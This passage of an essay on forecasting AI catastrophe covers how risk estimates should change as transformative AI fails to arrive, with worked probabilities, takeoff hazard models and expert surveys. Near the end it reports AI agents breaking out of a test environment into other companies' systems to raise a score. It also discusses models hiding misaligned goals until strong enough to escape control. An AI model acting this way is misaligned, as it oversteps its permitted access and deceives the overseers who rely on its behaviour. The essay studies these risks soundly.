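Now suppose that any catastrophe would happen five years after arrival. Only arrivals by the end of 2061 could then cause one by the end of 2066, so the starting probability is 7% (35 years × 2% × 10%). It falls to 6.25% after ten years without arrival and to 5% after twenty. It falls faster than in the table because the five-year delay leaves fewer years in which an arrival could cause a catastrophe by the end of 2066.

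### When later arrivals carry a different risk

Another ten years could make AI safer through more safety research or more dangerous through more competition. Suppose the conditional risk is 10% for arrivals up to the end of 2036 and a different value for later arrivals.

| Conditional risk after 2036 | Catastrophe by 2066, seen from the end of 2026 | Seen from the end of 2036, if no arrival |
|---|---|---|
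| 5% | 5% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 7.5% |
| 12% | 9.2% | 9% |
| 15% | 11% | 11.25% |

In the bottom row, arrivals in the first decade contribute 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe (20% × 10%) and later arrivals contribute 9 (60% × 15%), for a total of 11%. After ten years without arrival, the chance of arrival by 2066 falls from 80% to 75%, but any arrival would now carry the higher 15% risk, so the probability of catastrophe rises slightly, to 11.25% (75% × 15%).

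In the 12% row, later arrivals are also more dangerous, but the total probability of catastrophe falls because ten years without transformative AI have made it less likely to arrive by 2066.

To find the general condition, let R be the probability of catastrophe before the wait, p the probability the forecaster gave to arrival during it, and c the conditional risk of an arrival during it. If the wait ends without arrival, the probability of catastrophe changes by:

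p × (R − c) / (1 − p)

So it rises exactly when c is smaller than R. In words, waiting raises the total if an arrival during the wait would have been less likely to end in catastrophe than the forecaster thought the whole future was. In the example, c is 10%, and R exceeds 10% only if the later conditional risk is above 13.3%. If arrival by 2066 were certain, any later risk above 10% would be enough. (When catastrophe can lag behind arrival, c should count only catastrophes that happen by the final date.)

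A forecaster can get this wrong by updating the chance of arrival but not the average conditional risk. In the 15% case, that average starts at 11/80, or 13.75%. If she multiplies it by the updated 75% chance of arrival, she gets 10.3% and wrongly concludes that the danger has fallen. The old average is too low because it includes the safer arrivals she has just ruled out.

### State risk and step risk

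So far we have counted only the arrival of transformative AI as a danger, so waiting has added no risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

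Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to choosing when to operate on a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk, but only once. Postponing it doesn't remove that risk, and the daily risk continues in the meantime.

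A year without arrival postpones the step risk in the same way, while the state risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and existing AI continues. Suppose these dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year until transformative AI arrives. On the forty-year forecast, the expected wait before the end of 2066 is 24 years, so these dangers add about 2.4 percentage points to the 8%. If some outside event moved every arrival date ten years later, the 8% would apply by the end of 2076 instead, and the extra decade would add another percentage point of state risk.

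That extra point matters to someone in 2026 who is deciding whether to delay AI. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the probability of a state-risk catastrophe by 2066 falls to about 1.9% in 2036, because fewer years of risk remain. Getting through the decade safely doesn't show that it carried no risk.

Natural risks contribute so little to the state risk that they would hardly affect the sum above. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all of them together. Human-made risks are larger and much harder to estimate. Bostrom judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with AI's step risk. In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to his book, Kenzi Amodei objected that we see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must stop nearly all of them from spreading through space.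 That obstacle is probably not hostile AI, which would spread visibly. If it lies ahead of us, it may be a danger that comes before superintelligence. But it may equally lie behind us, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, so I would not raise the state risk much on this argument alone.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any risky technology already exists, halting technological progress is not safe, and faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner.

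### Is transformative AI itself a step?

McAleese treats superintelligence as a pure step risk. Once it exists, it either causes a catastrophe or is aligned and can prevent all others, so the total risk jumps and then stops growing. AI could instead resemble nuclear weapons, whose invention was a transition but whose danger has lasted for eighty years. In that case, AI's arrival would begin a new state risk that continues to add to the total.

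The table compares the two possibilities using the forty-year forecast. In the middle column, AI carries a 10% risk on arrival and none afterwards. In the right-hand column, the probability that AI has caused a catastrophe grows by half a percentage point each year after arrival.

| End of, if no arrival yet | Catastrophe by 2066, all risk at arrival | Catastrophe by 2066, risk builds up after arrival |
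|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2036 | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| 2046 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Two forecasters who in 2026 both put the chance of catastrophe by 2066 at 8% should differ widely by 2046 if transformative AI has not arrived, even if they agreed on how likely each arrival date was. If the danger builds up after arrival, a later arrival leaves less time for this before 2066. Most of the resulting drop in probability comes from choosing 2066 as the cutoff, since the danger would keep building afterwards.

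### A model with both kinds of risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines state and step risk in a model of the "takeoff period", which runs from an automated coder to TED-AI. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. At each moment, the chance of catastrophe per month is:

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The state hazard depends on how capable the current AI is. The step hazard is the danger of each unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of capability growth gives a danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. If developers halve their speed, they pass through the same steps but spend twice as many months at each level of capability, so without new safety knowledge, slowing down would only add risk. During a complete pause, only the state hazard remains.

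Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or an 11% probability. The AI Futures Project has suggested 1% a month as a possible cap for each company. Three companies at the cap would together create a 30% risk of catastrophe over a year.

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start would add 0.018 in state hazard, while the safety knowledge gained would cut the hazard of everything after the pause to 0.493. The new total is 0.511, or a 40% probability of catastrophe. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce this drop from 75% to 40%, so the drop is not a finding.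 The model adds a breakdown of the remaining hazard, less than a twentieth of which comes from waiting.

Waiting adds little risk there only because the pause comes early, when AI is still fairly weak. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, the hazard has reached 1.2 a month, half of which is state hazard. If developers stopped just short of TED-AI, the first month of the pause would still carry a risk of roughly 44%. So a forecaster can't assume that every year without arrival was equally safe, because a year in which AI stalls just below the threshold could be much more dangerous than one in which it stalls far below.

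For the formula to work, the arrival threshold has to come before the danger begins, which in this model means using the automated coder. All of the model's danger comes before TED-AI, so someone who defined arrival as TED-AI and counted only what happened afterwards would miss every catastrophe.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027. Multiplying that 50% chance by the 75% from the group's worked example gives a 37.5% probability that an automated coder arrives by November 2027 and the takeoff ends in catastrophe by about May 2029. Both the 50% and the 75% assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a forecast for the actual world has to allow for a slowdown.

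### By a date, within a window, or ever

"The risk from AI" may mean the probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date, within a rolling window such as the next ten years, or at any time. In the forty-year example, as years pass without transformative AI, the fixed-date probability falls and the ten-year probability at first rises.

The effect of waiting on the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe depends on the probability that transformative AI never arrives. The example treated the remaining 20% as "never", so the probability of a catastrophe by 2066 was the same as the probability of one ever happening. Suppose instead that half of this 20% is for arrival after 2066, with the same 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives. The probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe is then 9% in 2026 and falls only to 8.3% by the end of 2046. If 2066 ends without arrival, the probability of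 an AI catastrophe by 2066 is zero, but the probability of one later is still 5%.

If a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive eventually and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% whenever it does, her probability that it ever causes a catastrophe stays at 10% however long the wait. Judged by that probability, she should be as worried after ten years without transformative AI as she was at the start. A critic who expected her to be less worried may have been thinking of the probability of catastrophe by a fixed date.

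If other dangers carried a constant state risk of 0.1% a year forever, a catastrophe would be certain in the long run, with or without AI. Forecasters who put the probability of a catastrophe ever happening below 100% are assuming that state risk will eventually fall, perhaps because of AI. They should also say whether they mean a catastrophe caused by AI or by anything.

### Restating a published estimate

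People have published estimates for all of these questions, often without making clear which one they were answering. For instance, McAleese lists three estimates of the probability that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe in a single table. Two come from surveys of experts, who gave 18% and 5%. The third is Ord's, which McAleese gives as 10% "in the 21st century". The survey figures are conditional on high-level machine intelligence having been built, while Ord's already accounts for the chance that it isn't built this century and for the safety work he expected people to do. To make the survey figures roughly comparable to Ord's, we would multiply them by the probability that AI arrives this century. If that probability were 80%, they would become about 14% and 4%.

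An estimate with a firm date is easier to update as years pass. In 2022, according to Gan, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. To compare this with a forecast made at the end of 2026, we have to keep the event and the 2100 deadline the same and exclude the four years that have passed. The 25% alone isn't enough to do this, so suppose it combines an 80% chance that AI capable of a takeover arrives by 2100 with a 31.25% risk of takeover if it arrives, whatever the arrival date.

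| Assumed chance of arrival in 2023–2026 | Takeover by 2100, restated for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 24.9% |
| 10% | 24.3% |
| 20% | 23.4% |

If no such AI had arrived by the end of 2026, that alone would have lowered the estimate by less than two percentage points, even for a group that had thought early arrival quite likely. A forecaster who agreed with the 25% in 2022 and now says 15% must have changed her mind about something else, such as how well safety research is going.

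Converting the same estimate into a ten-year probability requires another assumption, about how the 80% chance of arrival was distributed over the years from 2023 to 2100. If it was spread evenly, the chance of a takeover between 2027 and 2036 is now about 3%. If the forecast had put 10% on arrival in 2023–2026 and 40% on the following ten years, the chance is now about 14%, even though both versions had the same 25% headline estimate in 2022.

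## Deciding whether later arrival is safer

The worked examples assumed a conditional risk for each arrival date, but a real forecaster has to choose these figures herself. Transformative AI has never arrived, so she has no record of early and late arrivals to compare. She can weigh the arguments, look at what other forecasters have guessed, and study AI that falls short of the threshold. Most people who have published guesses of the risk for different arrival dates think later is safer. They are probably right on average, but the reason for a delay can matter more than its length.

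### What people could do with more time

Safety research takes years, and adding people can't speed up some of it. In the Forethought essay, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. If transformative AI had arrived in 2018, almost none of them would have been working in the field yet.

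Some of today's problems look fixable with time. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also thought that if a company trained one soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so the world would be ready for it.

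The best reply is that researchers learn most from AI that resembles the dangerous kind, and a later arrival doesn't guarantee more time with it. Suppose AI stalls at its present level until the end of 2034, and then becomes transformative within a year. Researchers would have had eight more years with today's models but only one with anything stronger. If AI instead improved steadily and became transformative at the end of 2030, they would have had four years with increasingly capable models.

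Governments also need time to pass laws, more time to negotiate treaties, and years to staff regulators with people who understand AI. But extra years don't help much if governments keep falling further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments, and the experts' top worries included AI companies capturing their own regulators.

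More than 70% of the same experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, regulation depends more on events than on time, and a decade without a serious accident could produce less regulation than a single year with one.

### What could get worse by 2035

Ord asks his readers to imagine two arrival dates. If transformative AI came in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies would be much the same as now. In that case, he would bet on something like the *AI 2027* story, set off by a reckless company.

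If transformative AI came in 2035, much more could have changed. America would be in the presidential term after next. The companies now in the lead might have failed when a bubble burst. The core technology might be unrecognisable, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. China would have had 13 years under American chip export limits to get good at making its own chips, and it might have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its chips. Unemployment might be above 10%, and the public might feel strongly about AI and be far more willing to see it regulated.

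Some of these changes would make arrival safer and others would make it more dangerous. Ord concludes that people should rely less on plans tailored to today's world. The changes also give a forecaster reason to be less sure of the conditional risk for 2035 than for 2028. That uncertainty doesn't raise the average. If she thinks the risk in 2035 is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, she should use 20% in her calculation, just as she would if she were sure of 20%. But she should expect to revise that figure a lot as 2035 approaches and she learns which of the two risks applies.

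Four arguments do suggest that the average should rise.

The most familiar reason later arrival could be more dangerous is wider access. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing for a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $28 million in nine years, even without better algorithms. More groups could then build dangerous AI, including some that take no precautions. In the CFR survey, 54% of experts expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only a few. Brandt and Segal think the two camps disagree about whether the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. If it does, cheaper chips will mostly help the leaders build bigger systems, and groups with much smaller budgets will stay years behind.

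More competitors could raise the risk even if each is as careful as today's leaders. Suppose each developer that builds transformative AI has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 5% with one developer, 14% with three, and 46% with twelve. In practice, the chances aren't independent. Developers copy one another's methods, so they would often succeed or fail together, and the first safe system might help protect everyone from later ones. The number of competitors also affects how much each one hurries, and a delay by one country alone could make them hurry more. The Trump administration objects to a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

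A third argument is that a late takeoff could be fast. If transformative AI requires only one more idea, and companies keep building data centres in the meantime, whoever finds the idea can run it at once on an enormous stock of chips. Society would have less time to react than if the idea had come when chips were scarce. This argument assumes that the idea is the last obstacle. If AI is late because chips or electricity ran short, there is no such stock, and if progress comes from many small improvements, companies will use each one as they find it.

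Finally, the people who warned early may lose their audience just when they turn out to be right. Ord worries that by 2035 their ideas could seem discredited because so many years will have passed without the effects they talked about. Publishing a full range of dates instead of one year gives them some protection against this.

In 2026, at least, people warning about AI catastrophe have gained credibility. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the "very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But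 these warnings followed a year of rapid progress. A decade in which AI stalled would be a much harder test of that credibility, and would make Christiano's warning look foolish to many people even if the risk had been real.

Which of these arguments applies depends on why AI is late.

| Reason for the delay | What could make arrival safer | What could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to slow down | Years of research on strong models, and practice at cooperating | Many developers wait just below the limit and race if the agreement ends |
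| A breakthrough is missing | Time to build institutions | Safety methods designed for today's models may not suit the new kind of AI |
| Investment collapses | Fewer competitors and less computing | Safety research loses its funding too |
| War disrupts the chip supply | Less computing | Hostile governments develop AI in secret |

A forecaster who expects a late arrival mainly because of an international agreement should give it a much lower conditional risk than one who expects it because of a war. Forecasters should also update these conditional risks as the years pass. If a forecaster lowered the risk for 2035 because she expected a decade of safety research, and by 2032 hardly anyone has done any, she no longer has a reason for the lower figure.

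### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

Few people have published separate risk estimates for different arrival dates. The largest collection is in *Forecasting thread*, a 2022 online discussion where readers estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. Thirty-one people answered for all five. The table shows their median answers and Lifland's answers, which also include the chance of AGI arriving in each period.

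| AGI arrives | Median risk, 31 forecasters | Lifland's risk | Lifland's chance of arrival then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2029 | 75% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2039 | 63% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 46% | 50% | 25% |
| 2060 or later | 34% | 45% | 38% |

Thirty of the 31 gave a lower risk for the last period than for the first. Daniel Kokotajlo's figure fell from 95% to 50%, and Ryan Greenblatt's from 73% to 28%. The remaining person's figure rose from 25% to 45%.

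The estimates came from readers of forums where people worry about AI, so their high level is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The thread also didn't define "AGI", as one reader complained. The readers' judgment that early arrival is worse is more informative than the level of their estimates, because a group can be too pessimistic overall and still be right about that comparison.

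Lifland's reasoning explains why his estimates fall more slowly than most. He divided the futures that turn out well into three groups. In the first, which he gave a 10% chance, alignment is easy and extra time hardly matters. In the second, which he gave 20%, people solve alignment mostly through hard technical work, and extra time helps. In the third, which he also gave 20%, governments and companies slow AI down to allow time for that work. Lifland wasn't sure whether a later arrival would help there, since the leaders of a later race might not care about alignment at all. He guessed that it would help slightly, because it would probably bring more "warning shots", incidents that alarm people but aren't catastrophic.

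With both columns, we can calculate how non-arrival alone should change Lifland's total. The total starts at 50% and falls to 49% if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, and to 47% if it hasn't arrived by the start of 2040. If we replace his risks with the medians and keep his arrival dates, the total starts at 49% and falls to 46% and then 39% at the same dates. So even forecasters who think a late arrival is less than half as dangerous as an early one should lower their total only modestly in the first few years, because they already expected AGI to take a while and included the lower risk of a late arrival in their starting total.

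These numbers are the right ones for updating a forecast after a year without AGI, but they can overstate how much a delay would reduce the risk. The risk for 2040 is an average over all the worlds where AGI arrives then, including worlds where people delayed it because they had learned to cooperate. Those worlds are safer partly because of the cooperation. If an accident delayed AGI in a world without any cooperation, the risk would not necessarily fall as far.

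Like the thread, a comparison between people links later arrival to lower risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their median date for AGI was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. This is weak evidence about whether later arrival is safer, because a pessimist might expect AI to come early and to go badly without thinking that one causes the other.

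### Did surveyed risk move when the dates moved?

If early arrival is more dangerous, researchers who move their dates earlier should also raise their estimate of the risk. Repeated surveys offer a way to check this, but the newest don't collect those risk estimates. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Those policy views don't show what probability the researchers put on a catastrophe.

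The best series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the most useful comparison is between 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the group asked how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered.

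In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Between those surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. The researchers apparently didn't think the date affected the risk.

But the expected change is small. In the 2022 thread, the median risk was about a quarter lower for AGI in the 2040s and 2050s than for AGI in the 2030s. If the surveyed researchers thought the same way, moving the date 13 years earlier would have raised a 5% risk to between 6% and 7%. With Lifland's gentler slope, it would have stayed below 6%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median could easily stay at 5% even if opinions shifted by that much.

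The wording of the question also makes more difference than a change of this size. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. They also found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Critics complain that the survey exaggerates the risks, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Even if they are right, a bias that was the same in both years would mostly cancel out when we compare the two years' results.

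Comparing answers from different groups is far less reliable. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and people who attend an event about AI risk are unlikely to be typical. A forecaster who compared the Harvard figure with the one from 2023 and concluded that experts had become ten times more worried would be badly mistaken.

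### What weaker AI can teach

Each year without transformative AI now brings more experience with AI that is already powerful. In 2026 some of that experience was alarming. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying, on their own initiative, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that AI development might need pacing so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

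Engineers can learn from such a case which barriers failed, and researchers get a real example of AI pursuing a goal past the limits its makers intended, where before they had only arguments that this would happen. Executives and politicians may also become willing to act. None of this would have been possible if the first AI to break out had also been able to keep control of what it took. So the most valuable thing a delay can provide is probably a period when AI is capable enough to misbehave but too weak to make the damage permanent.

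The same incident also suggests that the conditional risk is higher than previously thought. If a company at the frontier can't keep today's agents inside a test, it will have more trouble containing stronger ones. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. A forecaster might therefore raise her risk estimate more for an arrival in 2028 than for one in 2035, because nobody would have time to fix what went wrong by 2028.

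Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and researchers looking at much the same models disagree about it. Some think companies have largely dealt with the worrying behaviour that appeared in recent models, while others say current models are still misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic if the models were more capable.

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses about today's safety methods: they will keep working on transformative AI, or they will fail on it. She gives each 50%. If the methods will keep working, she expects a new model to get through a year without serious misbehaviour 95% of the time. If they will fail later, she still expects a good year 80% of the time, because today's models are weak enough for the methods to cope. After a good year, the probability that the methods will keep working rises only to 54%:

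0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

After a bad year, it falls to 20%, because a bad year has a 5% chance under one hypothesis and a 20% chance under the other. Bad behaviour is much stronger evidence here than good behaviour. Evidence from several good years in a row would accumulate, but only if each year tested the methods in a new way.

There are also reasons to think the 80% might be close to 95%, in which case we would learn almost nothing from good years. A model that wanted to escape human control, and understood its situation, would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as that of an aligned model. People can check the work of weaker models but may not be able to check the work of a system that outperforms every expert. Some methods also rely on features that stronger AI may lack. For example, today's models do much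 of their reasoning in ordinary language, which researchers can read for signs of bad intentions. Experience with this method will be worth much less if companies switch to models that reason in a form people can't read.

The forecaster can learn more from weaker models by tracking how their behaviour changes as they improve. A decline in misbehaviour with each generation strengthens the case for a falling conditional risk if it appears even in tests that the models can't recognise as tests, but weakens the case if it appears only in tests they can recognise.

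### We are still here

Every civilisation that looks at its own past finds that it has survived, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It weakens a simpler argument for optimism that people sometimes make, that humanity has lived with dangerous technology for decades and survived.

Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear weapons and other existing dangers at 1% a year, and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of surviving eighty years is 45% under the first and 92% under the second, so ordinary conditioning on survival would lower the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 33%. On the selection argument, anyone able to ask the question was bound to find that humanity had survived, whichever hypothesis was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability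 stays at 50%.

The main reply uses a story from the philosopher John Leslie. You face a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, they all fire, and you survive. You should suspect that they meant to miss, even though you could not have observed your own death. In the same way, humanity's survival was more likely if the yearly risk was low, and this is true even if nobody could have observed humanity's extinction.

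Our survival so far seems to be some evidence for the lower risk. Defenders of the selection argument can answer that there may be a great many inhabited planets, so some would survive by luck even if the risk were high, and their inhabitants could all draw the same optimistic conclusion. But we know that people on this particular planet survived, which was still about twice as likely with the lower risk, and this seems the better argument. Survival is only weak evidence against small risks, though, because eighty years of it hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 0.01%.

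Where possible, the better evidence is the kind people could have observed whichever way events turned out. Near misses, smaller disasters and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face leave witnesses, so this problem affects a count of them much less.

The non-arrival of transformative AI is also mostly evidence of this kind. If it had arrived in 2026 and gone well, or gone badly more slowly, people would have been here to notice. Only an arrival that killed everyone at once would have left nobody to observe it. In the earlier example, two forecasts gave arrival in 2027 a 10% and a 2% chance, and a 2027 without arrival lowered the weight on the faster forecast from 50% to 48%. If a tenth of arrivals were instantly fatal, and we accepted the selection argument in full and left out those cases, the weight would still fall to 48%. The argument would cancel the update completely only if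 every arrival killed everyone before they could notice it.

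## How earlier technology forecasts were revised and how they fared

Experts have answered the same question about some technologies several times over the years, so we can measure how far their forecast dates moved. The simplest measure is how many years later the date gets per calendar year. The remaining wait shrinks by a year every year if this number is zero and stays the same if it is one, as people often joke about nuclear fusion.

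### Four surveys of AI researchers

The researchers who gave a median 5% risk of human extinction also forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined forecasts from the first three surveys.

| Survey | Researchers surveyed | Answers to this question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Wait until the 50% date |
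|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

Machines can't yet do every task, so these forecasts have no outcome, although the first 10% date has passed.

The 50% date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, although six years without such machines should have pushed the researchers' dates later. If the probability in the 2016 forecast rose in straight lines to the 10% and 50% dates, conditioning on non-arrival alone would have moved the 10% date to about 2030 and the 50% date to about 2064. The 2022 answers were 2029 and 2060. The 10% date therefore moved about as far as expected from non-arrival alone, while news of progress seems to have cancelled the effect on the 50% date, so the small change in that date doesn't mean the researchers learned nothing. Different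 people answered each time, so the match may be partly luck.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 50% date moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average date came only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Perhaps the researchers had become more confident that separate skills would add up to general ability. But the 50% date in 2023 also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the researchers named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their combined 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined 50% date was 34 years away. The gap between the two formats was larger than the 13-year change between surveys, though even 34 years was shorter than the combined wait in 2022.

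Forecasts of "full automation of labor" moved even more. That milestone should mean nearly the same thing, since it is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Its 50% date went from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. The 2016 figure came from only 97 people. Nobody can have good evidence for a 26-year delay followed by a 48-year advance, so much of this movement is probably noise.

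Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Adamczewski's own analysis of the 2023 results gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Extending the series with other surveys would also be a mistake. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. That survey covered different groups from the one behind the 2061 figure from 2016, and it set an easier threshold, under which machines need only match a typical human in most professions. The gap of more than a decade between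 the even-odds dates therefore doesn't show that experts pushed their forecasts back.

The fourth survey took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A cleaner method is to ask the same people twice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) since June 2025. In the summer of 2025, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from nine months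 later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, even though AI had progressed rapidly.

In the spring of 2026, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming most of the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen moves the experts' 50% date to around 2057.

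### Metaculus and the biological anchors

Dates moved much faster on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Forethought reports that the average expected wait for AGI there fell from about 50 years to about 5 between roughly 2020 and 2025. Five of those 45 years are time passing, so the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier, from around 2070 to around 2030, or eight years per calendar year. The group of forecasters changed over that period as AI became a popular subject, so some of the movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

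The meaning of a "short" timeline has also changed. In an essay cited by Forethought, the policy researcher Helen Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, it meant 10 to 20 years. Many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

Ajeya Cotra's revision is the best documented, because other people have worked out which of her assumptions failed. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with what she called "biological anchors", such as the computing done by a human brain or by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then forecast when companies could afford that much computing, and her model's median date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.

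Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. The anchors attracted most of the criticism but made little difference to the result, because the extremes cancelled out. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly good. Her big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make each unit of computing about 1.3 times as effective every year, when the real figure was about 3. Her main source was a study of an image-recognition test that had become easy, and algorithms have improved much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

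Counting computing and algorithms together, the model expected training to become 3.6 times as powerful each year, and it became 10.7 times as powerful. To see what that does to a date, we compare the logarithms:

ln(10.7) / ln(3.6) = 1.85

AI was advancing 1.85 times as fast as Cotra had assumed. If nothing else changed, a 33-year wait from 2020 would shrink to 18 years, moving the date from 2053 to 2038. Davidson had meanwhile extended the model to let AI speed up its own research, which moved the median to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into the extended model, it gave 2030.

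The original model had given dates that early less than a 10% chance. It treated guesses about several growth rates as known numbers, so its range of dates was too narrow. This error made the forecast too late, so a year without transformative AI could not have revealed it. A forecaster could have caught it within two or three years by checking the growth rates.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

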